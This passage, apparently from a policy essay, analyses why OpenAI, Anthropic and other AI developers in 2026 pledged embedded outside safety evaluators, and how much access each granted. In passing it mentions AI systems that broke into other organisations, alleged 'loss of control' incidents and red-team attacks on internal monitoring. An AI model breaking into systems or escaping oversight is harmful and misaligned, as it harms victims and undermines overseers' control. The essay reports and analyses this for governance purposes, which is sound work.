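The evaluators did not claim to have the access Altman had promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and a board committee will receive its full report.

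Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

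OpenAI defends the arrangement as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors can also ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not already approved.

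Critics took the limits more seriously. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. The critics' central complaint rests on terms that the evaluators themselves published, although Korbak has reason to be bitter and Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

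Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes a more generous view. He thinks OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable investigations, but still broke Altman's commitment. He also suspects Goodfire's part is closer to contract work than to independent assessment. His assessment seems fair. OpenAI has gone beyond nominal adoption, because it has let outsiders see unreleased models and agreed that they may describe what it refused to show them, but it has not adopted the norm if the standard is employee-like access.

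Google, Meta and xAI have done less. Musk and Hassabis endorsed embedded evaluators in September, and all three companies signed the White House accord, but none is known to have announced an agreement like Anthropic's or OpenAI's by early December. All five leading developers had promised some form of outside assessment, two had embedded evaluators, and one had announced employee-like access. The adoption share is therefore 100, 40 or 20 per cent, depending on which of these counts as adoption.

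### Why the pledges came that autumn

The summer's attacks were a common shock. They explain why chief executives suddenly became interested in embedded evaluation, which specialists had discussed for years. They may also explain which firms adopted it, since the two developers with embedded evaluators are the two whose systems had broken into other organisations. If two of the five firms had adopted at random, there would be a one in ten chance of getting this pair, so the match is only suggestive. The attacks explain less well why Anthropic moved first and gave its evaluators more than OpenAI did, since OpenAI's incident was the most notorious.

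Anthropic may have needed little encouragement. It had already let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring systems, and METR's study of its research began before Amodei made his pledge. If Anthropic was already moving this way, it looks more like the first person in Granovetter's square, who acts without waiting for others, than like someone who joined because others had.

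The effect of staff pressure is harder to assess. Employees of AI companies pressed for restraint, partly through the Pacing the Frontier effort, and an engineer who wants outside evaluators can now point to a competitor that has them. At OpenAI, the visible evidence suggests that staff had little influence. The company fired three employees who had worked on safety, who then said they feared it was retreating from embedded evaluation. Its November terms confirmed that fear. Staff may still have helped persuade OpenAI to sign any agreements.

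The companies also had reason to expect trouble from governments. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was investigating the industry. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company under such legal pressure gains from having independent experts on the premises, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI presented its agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's promise. The accord came 17 days after the pledges, so it cannot have prompted them, but its commitments were easier for OpenAI to keep than Altman's promise.

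Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators with employee-like access. The request could be self-interested, since a developer that already bears this burden gains if its competitors must bear it too. A firm in a stag hunt would also make this request if it doubted that the others would follow.

Imitation explains the pledges better than it explains what followed. Altman matched Amodei's words within hours. A month later Anthropic showed what employee-like access could look like in practice, and OpenAI still chose narrower terms. If a rival's adoption of a burdensome norm had strongly raised OpenAI's gain from adopting it, OpenAI's terms should have moved closer to Anthropic's. They still may, since a month is a short time to negotiate access to a company's most valuable secrets.

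OpenAI and Transluce say they plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so outsiders can see whether the access widens. If it widens after the summer's attacks have faded from the news and before any law requires it, the shock of the attacks and the threat of regulation will explain the access less well than they do now.
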